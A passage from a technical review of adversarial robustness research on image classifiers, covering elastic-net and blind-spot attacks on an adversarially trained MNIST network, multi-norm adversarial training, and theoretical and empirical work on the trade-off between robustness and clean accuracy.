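c · f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

with every pixel between 0 and 1. The function f is Carlini and Wagner's, with κ again the required lead of class t in logits. The weight β sets how much the L1 norm counts. With β = 0 the formula is Carlini and Wagner's attack.

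The two distance terms favour different perturbations. Changing one pixel by 1.0 adds 1 to the squared L2 norm, and so does changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each. The L1 norm is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second, so adding the L1 penalty makes the search favour large changes to a few pixels.

The L1 norm has a kink wherever a pixel equals its original value, and ordinary gradient methods handle such kinks badly. When Chen and colleagues tried Carlini and Wagner's search method on the new objective, changing β made almost no difference to the images. They switched to an algorithm that adds a shrinking step after each gradient step. The shrinking step resets any pixel within β of its original value to that value and moves every other pixel β closer to its original. With β = 0.01, a pixel that has moved from 0.200 to 0.207 returns to 0.200, while one that has moved to 0.600 goes back only to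 0.590. On an ordinary digit network, raising β from 0 to 0.01 cut the average L1 norm from 22.6 to 13.6 and raised the average L∞ norm from 0.51 to 0.85. The attack succeeded on every image at both settings.

### Three undefended networks and one target

Sharma and Chen ran a transfer attack. They trained three ordinary networks with the MIT network's architecture, which the competition had published, and built adversarial examples against all three at once. They started from 1,000 random MNIST test images and assigned each a random wrong class. For comparison, they ran PGD with and without its random starting point. PGD has no margin to set, so they tried budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and reported the smallest one that gave the highest success rate.

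The table shows how often the MIT network predicted the assigned wrong class. The sizes are averages over the successful images, and the elastic-net attack used β = 0.01.

| Attack | κ | Success | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | none | 68.5% | 188.3 | 8.9 | 0.60 |
| PGD without random start | none | 75.1% | 144.5 | 7.4 | 0.92 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 1.1% | 34.2 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
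| Carlini and Wagner | 30 | 69.4% | 68.1 | 4.9 | 0.87 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 50 | 92.9% | 117.5 | 8.0 | 0.99 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 70 | 34.8% | 169.7 | 10.9 | 0.99 |
| Elastic-net | 10 | 27.4% | 25.8 | 3.2 | 0.88 |
| Elastic-net | 30 | 85.8% | 49.6 | 5.2 | 1.00 |
| Elastic-net | 50 | 98.5% | 93.5 | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| Elastic-net | 70 | 67.2% | 148.9 | 10.4 | 1.00 |

At κ = 50, the elastic-net images have half the L1 norm of the PGD images and a slightly smaller L2 norm. Their L∞ norm is much larger, averaging 1.00, which means that practically every successful image had at least one pixel that changed completely from black to white or white to black.

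When any wrong answer counted as a success, PGD had a 99.9% success rate, but with a budget of 0.8 and an average L1 norm of 270. The elastic-net attack had a 94.5% success rate at κ = 30, with an L1 norm of 34, and a 99.6% success rate at κ = 50, with an L1 norm of 58.

### Why a larger margin helps

Only 27.4% of the images built at κ = 10 fooled the MIT network, although the undefended networks were almost certain of the wrong class. The margin κ applies to the undefended networks, and the MIT network has different decision boundaries. Suppose the wrong class's lead were 25 logits smaller on the MIT network for every image. An image with a lead of 30 on the undefended networks would then still fool the MIT network, but one with a lead of 10 would not. In practice the difference varies from image to image, so the success rate rises gradually with κ. The difference is presumably large here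 because the MIT group trained its network to resist adversarial changes.

Attacking three networks at once also helped. With a single undefended network, targeted success was 3.6% at κ = 10 and 67.2% at κ = 50. A perturbation that works on three separately trained networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them.

Larger margins also bring larger perturbations, but the PGD results suggest that size alone does not explain the trend. PGD perturbations with an L1 norm of 188 and an L2 norm of 8.9 fooled the network less often than elastic-net perturbations with norms of 50 and 5.2. The comparison is imperfect, though, because PGD changed no pixel by more than 0.6.

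The L1 penalty affects targeted success mostly at small margins. At κ = 10, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.01 lifted targeted success from 1.4% to 27.4%. At κ = 50, success was between 98.5% and 98.7% for every β that Sharma and Chen tried, and the stronger penalty only reduced the L1 norm from 107 to 93.

Sharma and Chen do not explain why targeted success fell to 67.2% at κ = 70. The likeliest reason is that the search often failed to find any image with so large a lead. This is an inference, but several results support it:

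- With a single undefended network, targeted success kept rising, to 82.7% at κ = 70. With three networks and any wrong answer allowed, it stayed at 99.8%. The fall appears only where the search is hardest, with one assigned class and three networks to fool.
- At κ = 70, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded 34.8% of the time, while the elastic-net attack with β = 0.0001 succeeded 74.3% of the time. The two objectives are almost the same at that setting, but the search methods differ.
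- Chen and colleagues saw a similar fall when they attacked a network trained with defensive distillation, and suggested that the optimiser may fail at large κ. Between κ = 50 and κ = 60, success on the hardest wrong class for each image dropped from 87% to 13%. On the easiest wrong class it stayed at 100%.

### What the result does and does not contradict

The MIT group had claimed robustness to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Even at κ = 10, the largest per-pixel change in a successful elastic-net image averaged 0.88, so these images do not contradict the claim. In the MIT group's own test within the 0.3 limit, an attack with κ = 50 had caused practically no more errors than the same attack without a margin.

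Sharma and Chen recorded only the class the MIT network chose, not its confidence, so their result doesn't show how many of these images a confidence threshold would have rejected.

They argue that L∞ should not be the only measure of how distorted an image looks. They compared elastic-net images built with κ = 10 with PGD images that had the same average L∞ norm of 0.8. The L1 norm was 19 for the elastic-net images and 270 for the PGD images, which looked far noisier. They found PGD's noise obvious even at a budget of 0.3, and at larger budgets a handwritten 1 began to look like a 3.

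This is a good argument against relying on L∞, but the images shown are not the ones that fooled the network most often. At κ = 10, only 39.9% of the images caused any error in the MIT network. The images that succeeded 98.5% of the time are much more heavily altered. The pixel values of an average MNIST digit add up to about 102, so a perturbation with an L1 norm of 93 is nearly enough to erase one digit or draw another. Dividing the squared L1 norm by the squared L2 norm gives a rough count of the altered pixels, about 65 at κ = 10 and about 147 at κ = 50, which is almost a fifth of the image. Some of the κ = 50 images may no longer clearly show the original digit, and Sharma and Chen did not test them on human viewers. The untargeted attack at κ = 30 is probably better evidence, since it fooled the network 94.5% of the time with perturbations that add up to about a third of a digit's brightness.

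### Why nobody could simply raise the limit

A defender can respond by training with a larger L∞ budget, but such budgets have a natural ceiling of 0.5. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker with at least that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey square, which neither a network nor a person could label. A defender can reasonably decline to guarantee robustness against attacks that large.

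That reply only partly answers an attack that changes few pixels. Turning a purely black-and-white image grey takes a change with an L1 norm of 392, about 15 times the average at κ = 10. An L1 limit of 30 would exclude the grey square and still admit many of the elastic-net images. The grey square is a reason not to stretch the L∞ budget to cover sparse changes, but they still need a limit under another norm. That limit has to be small too, because a few dozen pixels are enough to draw the bar that turns a 1 into a 7.

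Sharma and Chen did try larger L∞ budgets, retraining the MIT network against PGD at each budget from 0.1 to 1.0:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.38% | 95.53% |
| 0.2 | 99.00% | 92.65% |
| 0.3 | 98.16% | 91.14% |
| 0.4 | 11.35% | 11.35% |

Exactly 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images are 1s, so the network trained at 0.4 almost certainly classified every image as a 1. The networks trained at larger budgets did no better. Sharma and Chen concluded that 0.3 is the largest budget at which this training works, and considered this limit understandable because larger changes are so visible.

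At a budget of 0.4, a black pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a white one can fall only to 0.6. The two remain distinguishable, so the grey square does not explain the collapse. The training probably caused it. A network that ignores the image and gives every class a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3 whatever the attacker does. If strong attacks push the loss above that early in training, ignoring the image is the easiest way to reduce it. The MIT group's smallest networks had collapsed in the same way. Sharma and Chen tried one architecture and one training recipe, so a larger network or a gradually increasing budget might get past 0.4, although neither would protect against pixels that change by 1.0.

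The brightness thresholds in the MIT network's first layer may explain why L∞ training left it so vulnerable. They block small changes to the black background that fills most of a digit image, but a pixel that changes from 0 to 1 passes any such threshold. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reports that digit networks with these thresholding filters tended to be the ones vulnerable to gradient-free L1 and L2 attacks.

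### The blind-spot attack

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, kept the limit of 0.3 but changed the image from which they measured it. They first altered the contrast and brightness of each test digit with the formula

x′ = a·x + b

where pixel values run from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white, a is slightly below 1, and b is zero or a small positive number. The result is a slightly faded digit, sometimes on a dark grey background. They then searched for a perturbation of x′ with an L∞ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Because fading reduces the contrast, they also reported results under a stricter limit of 0.3 multiplied by a.

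| a | b | Clean accuracy | Attack success, limit 0.3 | Attack success, stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 94.9% | 52.3% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 82.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

The MIT network classified the faded digits as accurately as the originals, but it had almost no robustness to attacks on them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to blind spots, regions that contain valid images but few training examples. For several data sets, they used a network's internal features to measure how far each test image was from its five nearest training images, and found that attacks succeeded more often on the more distant images. They estimate that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images already lie in blind spots, and doubt that any practical amount of training data could cover every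 blind spot.

For the digits there is a simpler explanation. Fading with a = 0.9 and b = 0 raises a black pixel by 0.05, and the attack can then add another 0.3, for a total of 0.35. Zhang and colleagues report 13 combinations of fading and limit, and sorting them by this total puts the success rates in order as well:

| Highest value a black pixel can reach, from 0 to 1 | Attack success |
|---|---|
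| 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.35 | 75.2% |
| 0.36 | 82.5% |
| 0.40 | 93.7% and 94.9% |
| 0.50 | 99.6% |

This would be expected if the network relied on a brightness threshold just above 0.3. The distance measurements fit less well. At a = 0.7 and b = 0, the faded digits were hardly any further from the training images than the originals, although attack success rose from 9.7% to 98.6%.

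The blind-spot attack exceeds the training budget when measured from the original test image, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it lies outside the threat model. It still exposes a practical weakness, because a slightly faded digit is an ordinary input that any scanner might produce, and someone relying on the network would expect the protection to cover it. Training on digits with varied contrast might restore that protection. Zhang and colleagues agree that such additions can remove some blind spots, but they do not accept that anyone could list every variation for more complex images.

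### Training on several norms at once

In 2017, Chen and colleagues had already retrained an ordinary network with 9,000 elastic-net images, built from 1,000 training digits, added to its training data. The elastic-net attack still succeeded every time, but the average L1 norm it needed rose from 14.1 to 17.0. They generated the images once, before retraining, and did not update them to target the network's weaknesses as it changed.

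In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) extended the MIT method so that the inner maximisation covers every perturbation that satisfies at least one of several limits, for example an L∞ norm of at most 0.3 or an L1 norm of at most 10. They tried two ways of approximating this maximisation, both of which run a separate PGD attack for each norm. The "max" strategy trains on whichever of the resulting images has the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. With three norms, either strategy takes about three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

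Each of these attacks searches within only one norm. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* proposed multi steepest descent, an attack that can switch between norms. At every step it tries one move for each norm, projects each result back within that norm's limit, and continues from the one with the highest loss. The table compares digit networks trained in these ways, under limits of 0.3 for L∞, 2.0 for L2 and 10 for L1. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if every attack failed on it.

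| Training | Clean | L∞ attacks | L2 attacks | L1 attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 99.1% | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| L1 only | 99.3% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Max | 98.6% | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| Avg | 99.1% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

The first row supports Sharma and Chen's point better than their own images do. A network with the MIT architecture, trained only on L∞ perturbations, classified 4.2% of digits correctly when an attacker could change each one by an L1 norm of 10. That is equivalent to switching ten of the 784 pixels between black and white, which would leave most digits easy to read.

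Training on several norms repairs much of this weakness. Multi steepest descent raised accuracy under L1 attacks from 4.2% to 65.0% but lowered accuracy under L∞ attacks from 90.3% to 62.7%. The simpler strategies were unreliable. Nearly all the networks they produced kept more than 50% accuracy under gradient-based attacks but lost much of it under an attack that did not use gradients. Only about 10% of the training settings tried for the max strategy gave more than 40% robust accuracy, while about 40% of those tried for multi steepest descent gave more than 50%.

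The elastic-net images that transferred best had an average L1 norm of 93, and even those at κ = 10 averaged 26. Both averages are well above the training limit of 10, so the repair does not guarantee that these networks will resist such images.

On CIFAR-10, multi steepest descent reached 47.0% accuracy under all attacks, with perturbation limits of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The avg strategy reached 40.6%, the max strategy 34.9% and training on L∞ alone 15.6%. Averaging over norms can hide such differences. Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models and found that accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 percentage points below the average.

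### L1 attacks in 2026

In October 2026, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat retested the CIFAR-10 network trained with multi steepest descent (*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*). They used an L1 limit of 4, a third of the limit used in training, and attacked only the 8,174 test images that the network classified correctly. Two attacks fooled it on 12.1% and 12.8% of these images. The original results imply that attacks at the full limit of 12 fooled it on about 35% of the images it normally classified correctly.

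The study also ran the two attacks on other networks at the same limit of 4. The more successful attack fooled a network trained only on L1 perturbations on 8.7% of the images it had classified correctly, one trained only on L∞ perturbations on 28.5%, and an ordinary network on 96.0%. The L∞ network also has a different architecture, so training may not account for the whole difference. All these figures are minimums, since each attack ran only once per image. A stronger set of attacks raised the success rate on the ordinary network by about two percentage points.

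Shirian and colleagues mainly tested whether L1 attacks depend on a few very large changes, as the elastic-net images did. They kept the L1 limit and also capped how much any single colour value could change. On ordinary networks, attacks typically kept 97% of their success when no value could change by more than 32/255, or about 0.13, because they spread the change more widely. But the search has to account for the cap from the start. When Shirian and colleagues built uncapped images and trimmed the large changes afterwards, one attack's success fell to 3.8%, compared with 91.9% when it searched within the cap. A defence that only trims extreme pixels could therefore look strong until an attacker adapts to it.

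Adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to the cap. On the network trained on several norms, both attacks kept at least 95% of their success only when the cap was as loose as 64/255. On the L∞ network, one attack lost more than 5% of its success even at 64/255, the loosest cap tried. This fits the pattern on digits, where a network trained against small changes everywhere could still be fooled by large changes in a few places. But the second attack kept 97% of its success on the L∞ network at 64/255, and all of it on a similar ImageNet network at 4/255. How much an attack relies on large changes therefore depends on the attack as well as the training.

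## What robustness costs in accuracy on ordinary images

The adversarially trained MIT network classified 87.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, 7.9 points fewer than the same network with ordinary training. The loss depends on the perturbation budget. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network against PGD at several L∞ budgets:

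| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, mixing unaltered images into each training batch raised clean accuracy by 5.1 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. On handwritten digits, adversarial training at a budget of 0.1 did not reduce clean accuracy, while training at 0.3 reduced it by about two points.

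Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable or comes from the limits of current data and training methods.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which robustness and accuracy provably conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

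With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, and any single weak feature gives it 51.2% of the time. The average of all the weak features has the right sign 99.9% of the time, because its mean is 0.03 in the direction of the label and its standard deviation is 0.01.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change hardly affects the first feature, which is always +1 or −1.

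The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy against L∞ perturbations of 2η or more is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, robust accuracy can be at most 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 19%. For a classifier with 96% standard accuracy, the limit is 76%.

The limit comes from inputs where the first feature disagrees with the weak ones. This happens in 5% of unaltered inputs, and the weak features are then right. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on only 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the first feature in at most a fifth of these disagreements. The attack reverses the weak features, which creates a disagreement in the 95% of inputs where the first feature is right. These altered inputs look exactly like unaltered disagreements from the other class, so the classifier again follows the first feature in at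 most a fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs. In the remaining 5%, all the features now point to the wrong class. The classifier could get some of those right only by making some of its errors on unaltered inputs where the features agree, which would improve its accuracy under attack less than making the same number of errors on disagreements.

More training data cannot help, because the theorem concerns the distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues also showed that, for linear classifiers and a slightly larger η, ordinary training produces a classifier with more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Under the same conditions, adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, which leaves both accuracies at 95%.

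In this problem, the attack gives the weak features of one class the same distribution as the unaltered weak features of the other. A classifier that uses only those features is therefore just as confident in its errors as in its correct answers. A confidence threshold that accepts 99% of ordinary inputs would also accept 99% of the altered ones.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels none. Ordinary training on the strongly related pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. These results show that the mechanism can occur in images, but they don't establish that it accounts for the loss in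 deep networks. Tsipras and colleagues also stated their main claim more cautiously in a later version of the paper, writing that an inherent tension "may exist" where they had written "exists" in the conference abstract.

### TRADES: a weight between two kinds of error

If accuracy and robustness do conflict in practice, a developer needs a way to choose between them. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, who are a different group from the one behind the blind-spot attack, began by splitting the robust error into two parts:

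robust error = natural error + boundary error

A classifier's natural error is the share of inputs it gets wrong without any attack. Its boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. The wide MIT network had a natural error of 12.7%. The strongest PGD attack tried in 2017 raised its error to 54.2%, so its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

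Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, L is the cross-entropy, and x′ ranges over all images within ε of x. The first term compares the output on the unaltered image with the correct label. The second compares the outputs on the altered and unaltered images, without using the label. The weight β (1/λ in the original paper) sets how much the second term counts. The MIT method has a single term, which compares the output on the altered image with the correct label.

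During training, a version of PGD searches for the x′ that maximises the second term. The search has to start from a slightly randomised copy of the image because the two outputs are identical at the image itself, where the term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two-class problems, a loss of this form gives an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. They also proved that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every distribution and every classifier. The proof assumes an exact search for the worst x′, so it does not guarantee the robustness of a network trained with PGD.

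They varied β on a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, and tested it with 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18, but raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. With a very large β, the best classifier under this loss may be one that gives the same output for every input, because no perturbation can change that output.

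On the same wide architecture as the MIT network, TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the MIT network under the same attack. TRADES was better on both measures, so at least part of the MIT network's loss in clean accuracy was due to its training method. With β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy.

### Does the right answer change?

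Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a line cut into stripes of width ε, which belong alternately to two classes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a natural error of zero but a robust error of 100%, because an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has an error of 50% on both measures.

In this example, the attack changes a point's true class by moving it into the next stripe. A classifier that then changes its answer is correct, so the point is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

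The problem built by Tsipras and colleagues has a milder version of the same difficulty. Suppose the first feature is +1 and the weak features average −0.03. With the numbers above, the odds are more than a million to one that an unaltered input like this belongs to class −1. If an attacker made this input by altering one from class +1, −1 is still an error under the theorem, although it is the best answer for anyone who doesn't know about the attack.

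*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) analyzes only "consistent" perturbations, which leave the label probabilities unchanged. It argues that small changes to photographs are consistent. People classify both the original and the altered picture correctly, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust already exists.

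Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this argument. They point out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may rely on these features and so lose accuracy when adversarial training removes them. Human vision is good evidence against a large unavoidable loss of accuracy, but it cannot rule out a loss of a few percentage points.

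Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, make a more sweeping claim. They consider images as points in a cube in which every pixel runs from 0 to 1, and a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. A random image from that class is then either misclassified or open to an adversarial example of L2 norm at most ε, with a probability of at least

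1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the whole cube. If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and at ε = 1.5 practically every image is vulnerable, whatever the classifier.

But U grows extremely fast as a class becomes more concentrated. Suppose a class of 784-pixel images fills the cube evenly, except that each pixel uses only 97% of its brightness range. U is then about 23 billion, and at ε = 1.5 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Real digits are far more concentrated than that. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of pixels.

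### How far apart image classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether image classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. For every training image in four data sets, they measured the L∞ distance to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest such distance and half of it, which is the largest budget at which the neighbourhoods of two classes cannot overlap.

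| Data set | Usual budget | Smallest distance | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

They left out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. Test images were slightly further still from training images of other classes. Even the MIT group's budget of 0.3 on MNIST is below the limit of 0.369.

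If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, then a classifier exists that makes no errors on unaltered images or on images altered by up to r. It picks the class that contains the possible image nearest to its input. An unaltered picture of a dog is at distance 0 from the dog class and at least 0.212 from every other class. After a change of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from the dog class and at least 0.181 from the others, so the classifier still labels it a dog.

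Nobody can build this classifier, because it would need to know every possible image of every class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in the data sets. To extend their conclusion to new images, they have to assume that the data sets represent the full classes.

The argument depends mostly on that assumption, since the separation test is easy to pass. The L∞ distance depends only on the pixel value that differs most, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so almost any two photographs are far apart. Even a sample from the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed would pass. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, any two inputs from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker needs to change each feature by only 0.06. Yet no classifier for that problem can have both 99%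 standard accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues object that the theorem's two classes overlap and that it needs a budget of at least twice the mean shift η, whereas image budgets are far smaller than the distances in the table. But those distances are between whole inputs, while η is the shift in a single weak feature. In the constructed problem, the distance is above 4 and the shift is 0.03. Their measurements show that the benchmarks do not prove a trade-off, but they do not show that networks can avoid one.

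In their experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images and about 93% of training images under PGD attack. On test images, it correctly classified 83.5% without the attack and 43.5% with it. The network was accurate and fairly robust on the images it trained on, but did much worse on new ones. With ordinary training, accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 100% on training images to 93.8% on test images.

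Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, it raised a TRADES network's robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and its clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, compared with 96.7% for an ordinary network with dropout. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10, where dropout raised the clean accuracy of the network trained with the MIT method by 1.7 points but did not improve its robust accuracy. These results suggest that poor generalisation causes some of the lost accuracy, though dropout recovered only a fraction of it.

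### Too little data

Robust classification can require much more training data than ordinary classification. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues prove this for two classes that follow normal distributions around opposite centres. They choose the noise so that a single training example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. Robustness to L∞ changes of size ε takes on the order of ε²√d examples, where d is the number of features, and no learning algorithm can reduce this by more than a logarithmic factor.

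Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each equal to the label times a fixed +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use one training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. On a new input, the score favors the correct class by about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

However, the weights are mostly noise, and their average size is 4.1. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 10,200, enough to cause errors on roughly half of all inputs. Averaging 100 training examples cuts the noise in each weight from 5 to 0.5 and the average size of the weights to 1.0. The same attack then lowers the score by only 2,500, and the classifier still gets practically every input right.

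In the problem Schmidt and colleagues study, a classifier can be both accurate and robust if it has enough training data. They prove that robustness requires more data, but not that it lowers clean accuracy.

They also explain why digits are easier than photographs. In their second model, every pixel is either −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each pixel to −1 or +1 needs no more examples than it would for standard accuracy, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and the MIT network's first layer applied similar brightness thresholds. This is consistent with the MIT group's finding that accuracy on ordinary digits fell by only 0.4 points.

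Raghunathan and colleagues showed that clean accuracy can fall when data are scarce, even if every altered example is labeled correctly. They studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. When several sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, they used the one with the smallest Euclidean length.

Their simplest example has three features. The true weights of the first two are 1 and 0, and the only training example involves just the third. The model sets the first two weights to 0, which is wrong for the first and right for the second. Now add a correctly labelled example in which the first two features are both 1. Their weights must now add up to 1, and the solution with the smallest norm is 0.5 for each. This improves the first weight but worsens the second. If the second feature varies much more than the first among real inputs, the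 average error rises. With variances of 1 and 9, the mean squared error goes from 1 to 2.5.

The harm disappears once the training examples determine all the weights. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore predicted that adversarial training would reduce clean accuracy less with more data. On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as the number of labelled images grew.

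This seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on small training sets, especially of digits, and reduced it on larger ones. But both patterns can occur. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, when perturbations are small, the gap first widens and then narrows as data are added. The gap may have been widening for the digits and narrowing for the photographs, although neither study tested this.

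Extra images can also help without labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary network first labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains adversarially on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression, with unlimited unlabelled data, this method costs no standard accuracy. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and a budget of 8/255:

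| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| MIT method | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, MIT method | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With the MIT method, the unlabelled images raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. In a fair comparison, against an ordinary network that had the same extra images, the loss of clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. Scaling studies from 2024 onward tested how far more data can reduce this loss.

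The loss in accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Rotated and shifted objects occur in ordinary photographs, which may be why training on them helps.

### Simple classifiers and flexible ones

Another explanation is that a classifier has to be more complex to be robust than to be accurate. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran gave an example of a problem in which no linear classifier can be both accurate and robust, but a more complex one can. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues similarly that classifiers with stable predictions need far more parameters than fitting the data requires. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains the loss of accuracy in practice, because deep networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels.

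Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, study how much accuracy adversarial training would lose if the classifier could take any shape. For two classes, they compare the boundary of the best standard classifier with that of the best robust one. The distance between the two is at most a constant times ε if the standard boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. The result assumes that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other as a point moves away from the boundary.

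If the two boundaries are smooth, the loss of accuracy should be even smaller than you would expect from the distance between them. Only inputs between the boundaries receive a different answer, and both classes are almost equally likely there, so the extra error should shrink roughly as ε².

This does not contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which applies only when ε is at least 2η. If the attacker in their problem could change each feature by 0.01 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features would fall only from 0.03 to 0.02, and a classifier that used it would still be right 97.7% of the time. The new result does not settle whether 8/255 counts as small for photographs, because the constant depends on the unknown distribution of the images.

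Morris and colleagues extend their result to finite training sets, but only those with at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values and a budget of 0.031, that number has almost 7,000 digits. A network may not need as many examples as the proof does, but this requirement leaves the theory far from practice.

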